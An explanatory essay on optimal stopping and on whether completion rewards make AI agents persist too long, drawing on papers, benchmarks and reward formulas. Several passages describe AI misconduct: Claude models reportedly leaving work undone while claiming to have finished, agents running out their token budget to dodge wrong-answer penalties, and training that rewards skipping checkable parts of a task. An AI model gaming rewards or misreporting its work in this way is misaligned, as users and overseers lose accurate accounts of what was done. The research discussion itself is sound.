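# Does training AI agents to complete tasks make them persist too long, and can they judge what further effort is worth?

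## When is another step worth its cost?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a command line, and reading the results. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tool calls, keeps the history and enforces limits. A run is one complete attempt at a task (research papers also call it a trajectory or rollout). It usually has a budget, which is a limit on the steps, minutes, dollars or tokens it may use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and model providers charge by the token.

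Either the agent or the harness can end a run. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on pursuing a patient's case through a long series of actions. The agent can call a finish command at any point, and the harness cuts the run off after 150 actions. Of the 1,053 runs that left required work undone, 744 ended when the agent called finish and 219 ended at the limit. An agent over-persists when it continues after the available evidence shows that further work is not worth its cost, and it stops prematurely when it ends a run while further work is still worth its cost.

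Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning on task outcomes. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each run (in coding, typically by running tests), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring runs more likely. A completion reward gives a positive score for finishing the task and nothing for stopping without success. Actual rewards are often more elaborate. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), a project on recovery in tool-using agents, the reward for a completed task starts at 1 and drops by 0.02 for every step beyond the twelfth, down to a floor of 0.3, with a further deduction for repeating identical calls. An unfinished run can score up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions it matched. The formula adds nothing for correctly giving up.

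Many researchers suspect that rewarding agents for completing tasks teaches them to keep working when stopping would be better. This suspicion combines the claim that completion rewards bias agents toward continuing with the claim that agents cannot estimate what another step is worth in time, compute or money. Either could be true without the other, and the remedies differ. Changing the reward would address the bias, but agents that estimate poorly need better information about their chances of success. Without that information, even an unbiased agent would work too long on some tasks and abandon others too soon.

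### The comparison between continuing and stopping

Both claims assume a standard for when an agent should stop. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes the general problem as choosing when to act, based on observations that arrive one at a time, to maximise expected payoff or minimise expected cost. A stopping rule is any rule that determines whether to continue or stop given the observations so far.

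For an agent the basic comparison has two quantities. The marginal value of effort is the expected gain from one more unit of work, before subtracting its cost. The step cost is what that unit uses up. If the next step succeeds with probability p, success is worth V and the step costs c, the agent should take the step when

p × V > c.

The one-step comparison can favour stopping too early, because a step that isn't worth its cost on its own may make worthwhile later steps possible. The full standard is therefore to continue whenever some plan for the steps ahead, which may include quitting if early results are poor, has an expected gain above its expected cost. The chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains that if the one-step comparison favours continuing, then continuing is optimal, because taking one more step and then stopping is already better than stopping now.

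Money and time already spent are sunk costs, so they don't affect the comparison. The chapter's proofreading problem shows why. Each reading of a text costs a fixed fee, and each misprint left in the text costs a penalty. The fees already paid are part of the total whether the agent stops now or after one more reading, so they cancel out. The decision then depends on whether the number of misprints the next reading should catch, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds one fee.

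Past effort can still matter as evidence. Twelve failed attempts to fix a bug are evidence that the bug is hard or that the agent can't fix it, but losing the same amount of money to a faulty download isn't. Past spending also shrinks the budget, but the constraint is what is left, so an agent that started with that amount would face the same choice.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent is trying to repair a program. A fix within its reach exists with probability 0.8. If one exists, each attempt finds it with probability 0.2, independently of the other attempts. Success is worth $10, and each attempt costs $0.50.

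Before the first attempt the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is worth $1.60. That exceeds $0.50, so the agent should try. Suppose the attempt fails. Failure was certain if no fix exists and had probability 0.8 if one does, so by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) the probability that a fix exists falls to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.762.

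After n failures in a row, the probability that success is possible is (0.8 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.2). Multiplying this probability by 0.2 and by $10 gives the expected gain of the next attempt.

| Failures so far | Probability that a fix exists | Expected gain of the next attempt | Decision at $0.50 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | $1.60 | continue |
| 4 | 0.621 | $1.24 | continue |
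| 8 | 0.402 | $0.80 | continue |
| 10 | 0.300 | $0.60 | continue |
| 11 | 0.256 | $0.51 | continue |
| 12 | 0.216 | $0.43 | stop |

The break-even belief that a fix exists is 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.2 × $10 = $0.50. After 11 failures the agent's belief is just above that, so it should make a twelfth attempt. If that fails too, it should stop, even though its belief is still 0.216. The $6 it has spent by then should not affect the decision. A second agent that took over the task with the same belief, having spent nothing, should also stop.

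Looking one step ahead is enough here because every failure lowers the belief, and with it the value of another attempt. Once an attempt is not worth $0.50, no later attempt will be. A problem is called monotone if, once the one-step comparison favors stopping, it will favor stopping at every later stage, whatever happens in between. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that the one-step rule is optimal for such problems when the number of stages is finite. The result extends to an unlimited number of attempts under further conditions, which the repair example meets because its prize is bounded and its costs only accumulate.

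An agent that stops after 12 failures succeeds on 74.5% of tasks and spends an average of $3.06 per task, for an average net gain of $4.39. Stopping after 5 failures would reduce that gain to $3.53, and stopping after 30 would reduce it to $2.99. Missing the optimum by a few attempts makes little difference, since the average gain is $4.36 with a limit of 10 attempts and $4.29 with a limit of 15.

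The example also shows why the two claims are hard to tell apart from outside. If the agent gives up only after 19 failures, it may have had the right probabilities but acted as though success were worth $40 instead of $10, which would be a bias toward finishing. Or it may have valued success correctly but started with a belief of 0.95, instead of 0.8, that a fix exists. Both errors produce exactly 19 failed attempts and $9.50 of spending, so telling them apart requires an experiment that changes the incentive or the information and holds everything else fixed.

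*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) came close to such an experiment by varying the agents' instructions. Its 97 analytical tasks include points where a prerequisite has failed and the agent should stop. One set of instructions said that a justified stop counts as completion and that invalid continuation earns no credit. Under these instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly in 79% of these cases, up from 23%, but its accuracy where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-v4-pro stopped correctly in only 23% of cases, and 12 of the 13 agents remained below 50%. Another set of instructions, which stated the rules about prerequisites but didn't mention completion, raised DeepSeek's rate to 44% with almost no loss elsewhere.

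Pressure in the prompt to complete the task evidently affected one model strongly, but it cannot explain most of the failures that remained in the others. The experiment does not settle the claim about training, because a sentence in the prompt may not undo a habit learned in training.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, could follow the optimal policy in a search puzzle when it was given the true probability that each of several boxes held a prize. In more realistic tasks (answering factual questions with optional retrieval, and reading files of uncertain format), agents without such estimates did not behave optimally, even after reinforcement learning with a reward that fell as they used more resources. At least in these small settings, the model could calculate when to stop if it had the probabilities, and estimating them was harder.

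### When failure makes the next attempt more promising

Some searches get more promising as they go on. Suppose a bug is certain to be in one of ten files, each equally likely, a check costs $1.50 and finding the bug is worth $10. The first check has a one in ten chance of success, so it is worth $1.00, and by the one-step comparison the search should not start. But searching until the bug is found takes 5.5 checks on average, which cost $8.25, and always yields the $10. Each failed check rules out a file and raises the chance that the next check succeeds. From the fifth check onward, the next check is worth more than it costs, even by the one-step comparison.

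So a long string of failures is not by itself a sign that an agent has persisted too long. In the repair example, each failure is evidence that the whole effort will fail, whereas in the file search, each failure narrows the search. The same distinction appears in the fishing problem in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*. If each remaining fish becomes less likely to bite over time, it is optimal to decide whether to continue by comparing the next moment's expected catch with its cost. If the fish become more likely to bite, that comparison is not enough.

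Preparatory steps raise a similar difficulty. Suppose that after its twelfth failure, the repair agent could spend $0.50 writing a test that reproduces the bug. The test wouldn't fix the bug, but it would raise each attempt's chance of finding a fix, if one exists, from 0.2 to 0.6. The test and one further attempt would cost $1.00 together and bring an expected gain of 0.216 × 0.6 × $10, or about $1.29. Stopping after 12 failures was right only because the sole alternative was another attempt of the same kind. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) deals with a more abstract preparatory step, which has an immediate cost and changes which family of hypotheses is available, so its benefit is spread over all the remaining rounds.

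*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) notes that a planner can undervalue thinking if it assumes it will think for only one more cycle, because the benefit may take many cycles to appear. But when the forecast was extended over several cycles, errors accumulated and the planner performed poorly. An agent with unreliable estimates may do better with a short horizon, even though a short horizon biases it toward stopping.

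### Weitzman's rule for costly search

Agents often have to choose which step to take next as well as whether to continue. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a simplified version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each of which costs c to open and holds an uncertain prize X with a known probability distribution. The searcher may open the boxes in any order and stop at any time, and keeps only the best prize found.

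Weitzman's solution assigns each box a reservation value z, which solves

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

The left side is the average amount by which the prize beats z, counting zero when it does not. A searcher already holding a prize worth z would be indifferent between keeping it and paying to open this box before stopping. The optimal policy is to open the closed box with the highest reservation value next and to stop once the best prize in hand exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

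In his own example, with interest and development times left out, a firm can develop two processes, alpha and omega, but use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and would save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and would save 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing.

- For alpha, 0.5 × (100 − z) = 15, so z = 70. The outcome of 55 lies below z and contributes nothing.
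- For omega, 0.2 × (240 − z) = 20, so z = 140.

The firm should start with omega, even though alpha has an expected net gain of 62.5 and omega only 28. If omega delivers 240, the search ends because that exceeds alpha's cutoff of 70. If omega delivers nothing, the firm develops alpha. The expected net gain is 78 in this order and 75 in the reverse order. Weitzman also included a 10% interest rate per period and a longer development time for omega, which narrowed the gap to 56.3 for omega first against 55.9 for alpha first. A box is worth opening early because it might end the search, so its poor outcomes hardly affect the order.

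When each box either contains the same prize R, with probability p, or is empty, the formula for the reservation value reduces to z = R − c/p, and the searcher should first try the option with the highest chance of success per dollar. Suppose fixing a bug is worth $10. A quick patch that costs $0.10 and has a 10% chance of working has a reservation value of $9.00. The searcher should try it before a rewrite that costs $2.00 and has a 60% chance of working, because the rewrite's reservation value is only $6.67.

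The rule is appealing partly because each reservation value depends only on the box's own prizes and cost, as the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) also stresses. This requires the boxes to be independent. Weitzman notes that his model leaves out learning about correlated prizes, and Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, assume independence because otherwise they could not derive the optimal search strategy. An agent's repeated attempts at one bug are correlated, since each failure is evidence about the other attempts. In the repair example, the reservation value still gives the right answer if the agent recomputes it after each failure. It starts at $6.88, falls to $0.22 after 11 failures and drops below zero, the value of leaving empty-handed, after the twelfth. This works because the prospects in that example can only get worse, but it would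 mislead the agent in the file search.

Two recent projects apply stopping thresholds to language models. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer a model generates to a prompt as another identical box. The distribution of answer quality is unknown in practice, so their algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the threshold, revises it with every sample, and stops once the best answer so far exceeds it. It matched the quality of drawing a fixed number of samples while generating 15–35% fewer on average. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that revise their own output. For all three models measured, the gains shrank with each round while token use and spending grew roughly linearly. Under those conditions, using the same threshold at every round is optimal, and it outperformed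 the common practice of stopping after a fixed number of rounds. Both projects had a usable measure of quality after each attempt, which an agent halfway through a long task often lacks.

### Time, tokens and money on one scale

Every calculation above measured both benefits and costs in dollars. Real steps also use tokens and time, which we can compare with the benefit only after converting them into the same unit. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives the general form of this comparison. It defines the expected value of computation as the net change in overall value that an agent can expect from spending more resources on reasoning. In the simple case where benefits and costs can be added together, this is the improvement in the result minus the extra cost of inference, both measured in utility (a common measure of how good or bad an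 outcome is).

Their example is a program that advises on a 75-year-old patient in intensive care with sudden breathing difficulty. More computation would give a more precise estimate of the probability that she is in respiratory failure and needs a ventilator. If she is, every moment of delay reduces the benefit of treating her. The expected harm from another second of computing therefore depends on how likely the emergency is and how fast the harm grows with delay.

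How time is converted to money can change the answer. Suppose each attempt in the repair example uses $0.30 of tokens and takes two minutes. If nobody is waiting, the tokens are the only cost, and the agent should stop after 14 failures. If a user values the wait at $6 an hour, the two minutes add $0.20, which gives the original $0.50 and 12 failures. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour sits idle during the attempt, it costs $2.30, and the agent should not try at all, because the expected gain from the first attempt is only $1.60. Anyone who says an agent persists too long is therefore assuming a price for time, even if they don't state it.

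Ding and colleagues discount the reward for success, multiplying it by a factor below 1 for each exploratory step. With a factor of 0.9, looking up a document that raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.8 is worthwhile, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than 0.5. With a factor of 0.6 it is not, because the product is only 0.48. The discount favours speed, but unlike a penalty subtracted for each step, it never makes quitting better than trying again, because a failed run gets zero reward however long it lasted.

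Researchers treated thinking as an action with a cost long before language models existed. Horvitz and his co-authors credit the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1952 distinguished rationality that ignores the cost of inference from rationality that accounts for it, and who in 1968 applied the approach to search in game-playing programs. *Selecting Computations* (2012), by Hay, Russell, Tolpin and colleagues, traces another line through Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information (1966) and James Matheson's 1968 work to Eric Wefald and Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors. Russell and Wefald used an explicit model of what computations achieve to control a program that played Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition of the value of a computation: the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and continuing optimally, minus the cost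 of the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same criterion to reasoning in language models.

Estimating the value of a step also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that a good reasoner that deliberates perfectly about whether to deliberate will probably do worse than one that skips this entirely, because it uses more computation to reach the same solution. Some deliberation of this kind is better than either extreme. For the repair agent, with $0.50 at stake per attempt, a rough estimate of the odds is worth making, but not much more.

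## Why might rewarding completion teach an agent to continue?

The repair agent stopped after 12 failures because each attempt cost $0.50. A plain completion reward leaves that cost out. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 for any other outcome, with no penalty for extra steps, and the harness ends the run after 100 attempts. An agent that stops without a fix gets 0. If it tries again, it succeeds with some probability p, and if it fails, it can still stop and get 0. The expected reward for continuing is therefore at least p. With V = 1 and c = 0, the earlier test, p × V > c, becomes p > 0, and the agent has no reason to stop before the limit.

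The agent fixes 80.0% of the programs instead of 74.5%, but at the true price of $0.50 an attempt, it spends $12.00 per task to earn $8.00 on average. That is a loss of $4.00 per task, compared with a gain of $4.39 under the best stopping rule.

The same conflict appears when an agent must decide whether to continue after 12 failed attempts. If it stops there, it fails the task. If it continues to a limit of 30 attempts, it succeeds 21% of the time, so a completion reward favours continuing. The extra attempts cost $7.59 on average and bring in $2.12, but the reward doesn't include their cost.

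If success is impossible, p is 0, and the reward favours neither continuing nor stopping. To predict that agents will keep working on impossible tasks, we also have to assume that they carry over a habit of persisting from tasks where it helped. And continuing can lower the expected reward, because an agent that already has a probably correct patch can break the code or hit the limit before it submits.

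### How training scores an honest report of failure

Many training algorithms compare each run with other runs at the same task by subtracting the group's average score from the run's own score. The difference, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely the algorithm makes that run's choices. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) analyse this method for language models that solve maths problems under a hard token limit.

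Suppose eight runs attempt a task and all fail. Seven use up their budget, and one stops early and accurately reports that the task can't be done. Every run scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and the algorithm learns nothing from the group. If one of the eight succeeds instead, the average score is 0.125. The successful run gets an advantage of +0.875, and the other seven get −0.125, whether they used up their budget or reported that they were stuck. An honest report therefore gets a negative advantage when another run solves the task and zero advantage when none does. Chen and Li show that if abstaining and running into the token limit earn the same reward, shifting probability from one to the other doesn't change the training objective.

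Guarding against false claims of success doesn't give an agent a reason to stop. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) bases the score only on what a verification program returned, so the model gains nothing by claiming that its code is correct or by truthfully saying that it has failed.

An obvious remedy is to reward honest abstention. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) models a run as ending either in an answer, with its own reward, or in an abstention, with a separate reward r. But if steps carry no penalty, the agent can try again and still collect r later. One more attempt followed by abstention is worth p + (1 − p) × r, where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and this is never less than r. Such a reward encourages the agent to be honest at the end of a run, but it doesn't make the agent stop sooner unless steps also carry a penalty. If the repair agent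 pays $0.50 an attempt and an honest report is worth $2, it should stop after 10 failures instead of 12.

Penalising wrong answers can even give an agent an incentive to use up its token budget without answering. Chen and Li consider a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for none. Not submitting then scores better on average than submitting if the share of submitted answers that are correct is below λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 20% for λ = 0.25. A weak solver can therefore avoid the penalty by reasoning until its tokens run out. Their models used no tools, but the calculation applies to any agent whose unfinished runs score better than its wrong ones.

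Rewarding a successful run can also reinforce the failed attempts within it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent whose runs can be so long that the model has to summarise its progress and continue from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model produced in the run. If the fifteenth attempt at a bug succeeds, training also makes the fourteen earlier decisions to try again more likely. Failed runs make the same kind of decision less likely, so wasted steps don't become more likely on average merely because they appear in successful runs. But unless training penalises extra steps, a success on the fifteenth attempt receives the same reward as one on the second.

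The algorithm can also affect run length for a reason unrelated to rewarding completion. A common version of the group comparison divides each run's update by its length. It therefore penalizes each token in a failed 10,000-token run only a tenth as much as each token in a failed 1,000-token run. Cursor removed the division because it introduces a length bias.

### A training penalty of the wrong size

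Developers can penalize each step during training. In the repair example, an agent that fully adapts to this penalty will stop once the expected gain from the next attempt falls below it, regardless of the attempt's true cost. The results in the table are calculated using the true cost of $0.50 per attempt.

| Training penalty per attempt | Failures before stopping | Tasks solved | Average net gain at the true cost |
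|---|---|---|---|
| none (limit of 100 attempts) | 100 | 80.0% | −$4.00 |
| $0.05 | 23 | 79.5% | $3.66 |
| $0.50 | 12 | 74.5% | $4.39 |
| $1.00 | 7 | 63.2% | $4.04 |

With a penalty of $0.05, a tenth of the true cost, the agent accepts nearly twice as many failures before quitting. With a penalty of $1.00, twice the true cost, it quits five failures too soon, and above $1.60 it wouldn't make even a first attempt. A mismatched penalty can therefore make an agent persist too long or quit too early. A developer who looked only at the share of tasks solved would prefer no penalty.

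The reward for stopping also affects whether an agent continues. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model edits an image in rounds and can declare it done after any of them. At first, stopping broke even with continuing only if the model was certain the image was correct. Adding a bonus for correct stops and a penalty for editing an already correct image lowered that threshold to 50% confidence. The model then declared 112 incorrect images done.

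### Discounts, length penalties and step limits

A discount puts a price on delay. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, consider a model that gathers information and decides at each step whether to continue or terminate. One of their examples is a medical assistant that can ask a patient another question before the diagnosis. The objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × 1{aₜ = terminate} × r(x, yₜ), summed from t = 1 to T.

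Here x is the problem, yₜ is the answer at step t and r is the quality of that answer. 1{aₜ = terminate} equals 1 at the step where the model terminates and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and a model that doesn't terminate within T steps gets no reward. This discount, like that of Ding and colleagues, can't make stopping better than another attempt for an agent with no answer to submit, such as the repair agent after 12 failures.

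An unannounced step limit acts much like discounting later rewards. If the harness may cut a run off at any step with probability h, and a run that is cut off earns nothing, a success t steps away is worth only (1 − h)ᵗ of its full value. This gives an agent with a plausible patch a reason to submit it, though an agent with nothing to submit still has no reason to stop. Suppose a patch has a 0.7 probability of passing, and another round of checking would raise that to 0.8. The check is worthwhile only if the risk of being cut off before submitting is below 12.5%.

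How developers score overlong runs changes this calculation. In *FrogNano* (2026), a project that trains a small coding agent, a run that solves the task but hits a limit on turns, time or text gets 0.5 instead of 1. With that partial reward, the agent in the example should accept a risk of up to 22%. Other developers drop overlong runs from training, so running over is not penalized. Cursor keeps them in and cites one group's finding that leaving them out made outputs grow too quickly.

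Length penalties are also common, but several apply only to successful runs, so they encourage agents to solve tasks faster but give them little reason to abandon one. *FrogNano* allows N free tokens and then lowers the reward of a successful run by α × ln(n/N), where n is the number of tokens used and α sets the strength. Every failed run gets 0, however long it was. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a penalty that applies only to unusually long runs with a score of at least 0.9, and only if at least a quarter of the group shares the top score. These conditions spare failed attempts and rare successes on hard problems. In a comparison run that applied a penalty continuously, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7.

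Other penalties don't measure how long an agent continues overall. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), a coding agent's patch scores 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and a separate penalty applies to any single turn with a response longer than 2,048 tokens. An agent can therefore take a hundred short turns without incurring the length penalty.

Cursor's penalty depends on x, a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns:

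C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)).

The constants k and q set the curvature. The penalty always rises with x, but its slope, (1 + kx)^(−q), falls as x grows. Cursor chose this shape so that the model would be quick on easy requests and think longer on hard ones. If the true cost of a step is constant, however, the penalty for each further step becomes too small as a run gets longer. In the repair example, if x counts attempts, k = 0.1 and q = 0.5, a penalty of this shape that starts at about $0.50 an attempt moves the stopping point from 12 failures to 14.

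### How length penalties could make agents finish early

A per-step penalty that also applies to failed runs can teach an agent to quit. Suppose two runs fail, one after 10 steps and the other after 30, and the penalty is 0.01 per step. They score −0.10 and −0.30, so the shorter run gets an advantage of +0.10 and the longer one −0.10. Without the penalty, both advantages would be 0. Training therefore favours giving up early on tasks that no run solved, even if a longer run would have solved them.

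A correct penalty can become too high when the tasks change. Stopping after 12 failures is right when success is worth $10. If fixing a user's bug is worth $100 and each attempt costs the same as before, the agent should continue until it has failed 23 times. An agent trained on the $10 tasks may still stop at 12.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that something like this happened to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, he often saw them leave parts undone and claim to have finished. Opus 4.5 would often stop just before it ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Greenblatt guesses that a length penalty in training may have rewarded finishing earlier, or that runs that exceeded the context limit may have failed because the harness cut them off. Opus 4.6 tended to stop at around 500,000 to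 700,000 tokens, well before its limit of 1 million, so an imminent cut-off explains its behaviour less well unless it learned the habit under shorter limits.

He also guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious. A completion reward would do this if its check covered only half of what the user asked for. The agent would lose no reward by leaving out the other half, and with any penalty on length it would score higher by doing so. Rewarding completion can therefore make an agent stop too early if the check is incomplete.

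### What the argument assumes about training

The calculations show which behaviour a given reward favours. Applying them to real agents means assuming that developers use such rewards and that training gets close to the favoured behaviour. The assumption that steps carry no penalty is often false, since *FrogNano*, Cursor and *Bench2Robust* all penalise length in some form. But *FrogNano* and *Bench2Robust* do so only when a run succeeds, so a long failure is penalised no more than a short one.

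Some evidence supports the assumption that few training tasks are impossible. The forum post *We need to RL less* quotes a writer who argues that the best training tasks are those a model probably fails in one try but solves within 64, and that AI companies try to buy such tasks. This selection would remove most tasks on which giving up is right. Some training methods remove them automatically. For example, *FrogNano* discards every group of runs that all have the same raw score, which includes every group on an impossible task. *Bench2Robust* deliberately includes unsolvable episodes, but doesn't claim that its reward taught the agents to abstain.

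OpenAI is a clear exception. Its GPT-5 system card describes giving the model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks lacked network or hardware access, or were too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or removed material that the request depended on. OpenAI aimed to reduce false claims of success, and rewarding the model for admitting failure does not by itself penalize the steps it takes before the admission.

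The right share of impossible tasks to include in training is also uncertain. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that making 10% of the training maths problems unanswerable helped models recognise the limits of their knowledge, but raising the share to 50% could reduce accuracy on answerable problems.

Developers also value persistence for its own sake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model as one that "keeps going until it's done". A company that wants persistence might choose persistent models during testing even if its training reward didn't favor them, so a released agent's persistence doesn't show that the reward caused it.

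Finally, the argument depends on habits from training carrying over to longer runs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* ends every run after at most 20 turns. An agent trained this way has no experience of turn 300 of a longer task, and the reward does not determine what it will do there.

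## Does changing the training change when agents stop?

If the argument from reward design is right, rewarding completion should lengthen runs and penalizing each step should shorten them. Researchers can test this by training copies of a model in different ways, or by measuring one model before and after training. Most who have done so counted tool calls in question answering or mathematics, where a run normally ends when the model answers. Their results show how long a model works before answering, but rarely whether it would give up on a task it can't do.

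### Before and after training on outcomes

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained openly available Qwen2.5 models to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on problems from AIME, an American maths competition.

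*MTA-Agent* (2026) reports a similar change in an agent that searches the web with text and images. Before reinforcement learning, the agent averaged 2.27 turns per run, and 32% of its runs stopped after one turn. Afterwards it averaged 4.28 turns, and 32% of its runs reached the six-turn limit, so the average may understate how long the agent would have continued without the limit. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model solving number puzzles went from an average of less than one working tool call per run to about one, and its accuracy also rose.

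Some of the extra calls in the longer runs may have been worth making. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the 7B model solved 10% of the 2024 AIME problems before any of this training and 40% after it.

Training can also shorten runs. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent that already made dozens of calls per question. After reinforcement learning, its calls per correct answer fell from 28.09 to 24.01 on one version of a web-search benchmark and from 40.03 to 37.12 on another, and it finished more questions within its limits. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained only for accuracy stayed near one call per problem.

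In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the same reward can lead agents to stop either earlier or later. They made three copies of a model that can zoom into images and run code. Each copy first learned to imitate 2,000 recorded runs. Of these, 500 used no tools and were the same for all three copies. The other 1,500 used tools, and the number of tool calls in them differed between copies. All three copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers.

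| Calls in the tool-using runs it imitated | Runs with any tool call, before reinforcement learning | Runs with any tool call, after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% |

In their simplified model of training, the probability I that a run uses a tool changes at the rate

dI/dt = I × (1 − I) × (C − D),

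where C is the success rate of runs that use tools and D is the success rate of runs that don't. The formula has no cost term, so even a tiny advantage for tools keeps pushing I upward. If tools do harm, training removes them. The third copy was 20 percentage points less accurate with tools than without them before reinforcement learning, and it learned to avoid them. But in the few runs where it still used tools, it made more calls than before (6.3 on average, up from 5.6).

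This fits the reward argument, which is only that a completion reward favours continuing when continuing raises the chance of success. It contradicts the broader claim that such rewards always lengthen runs. The number of calls in the imitated runs may not explain why the copies differed, because the runs with many calls also contained much less reasoning before each call (161 tokens on average, against 623 in the runs with one call).

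The training algorithm also affects how much an agent searches. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B search agent with two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. On a set of factual questions, the agent made 3.28 searches per question when trained with PPO and 1.70 when trained with GRPO.

### Adding a price for each call

Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls as the number of calls rises. Zeng and colleagues instead started with models they had already trained on outcomes alone and subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer. The table's first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the last three come from Zeng and colleagues, who counted rounds of calls.

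| Model and test | Calls, no price | Calls, with price | Correct, no price | Correct, with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, factual questions (PPO) | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| 7B, factual questions (PPO) | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| 7B maths model, AIME 2025 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 40.0% | 35.8% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 54.7% | 53.3% |

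These are the most direct tests of whether the reward affects the number of calls, and it clearly does. Across three maths benchmarks, the penalty on calls cut the number made by Zeng and colleagues' 7B model by two-thirds but lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points, so most of the calls it removed had added little accuracy. The losses on AIME are hard to interpret because each year's competition has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

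The comparisons aren't perfectly controlled. In the search experiments, Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to call tools only when necessary. They didn't change the prompt in the maths experiments, and tool calls still fell by more than half. Zeng and colleagues raised the number of runs per problem to 32 when they trained with the penalty, which may have contributed to their result.

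In both projects the price applies only to correct answers, so the agent still has no direct incentive to abandon a hopeless search.

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also penalizes extra calls in failed runs. Its reward gives a failed run partial credit for the evidence it found, and multiplies that credit by a factor that falls as calls exceed a budget estimated for the task. If two failed runs found the same evidence and both exceeded the budget, the one with fewer calls scores higher. A failed run that found nothing scores zero, however long it was.

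They tested the result on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that often take many steps. The 9B model's average fell from 8.26 calls to 3.42, while its success rate barely changed (40.2% before, 39.8% after). The share of runs that hit the 20-call limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4%. Almost all of the original model's runs at the limit had ended in wrong answers, so much of the reduction came from runs that were failing anyway. This resembles learning when to give up, but the trained model may just have guessed sooner. A 27B model's average fell from 10.66 calls to 5.20, and its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%.

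Ye and colleagues compared their models with the untrained originals, not with copies trained the same way without a price. Their experiment therefore shows that training with a price can shorten runs, but not that training without one lengthens them.

Penalizing tool calls can also make agents stop too early. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that each need a few facts, the 9B model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% when it used its more frugal setting. When Ye and colleagues tried Wang and colleagues' method on the 27B model, the model made only 0.01 calls per run. Wang and colleagues found that adding the penalty to the reward, instead of multiplying the reward by it, let a model get a higher reward by calling fewer tools without answering correctly.

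*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it learns when they help. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) leaves room for exploration by penalizing a run only if it makes over 50% more tool calls than a reference solution. If the reference solution uses four calls, for example, the model can make six without penalty.

### Training the decision to stop

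Liu and colleagues' method, CaRT, trains a model to decide whether to continue or stop. In their medical task, one model plays a doctor and asks questions, another plays the patient, and a third reads the conversation after each answer and makes that decision. Once it stops the conversation, a separate model gives a diagnosis. To score each point in a conversation, they asked the diagnosing model for 50 diagnoses and counted how many were correct.

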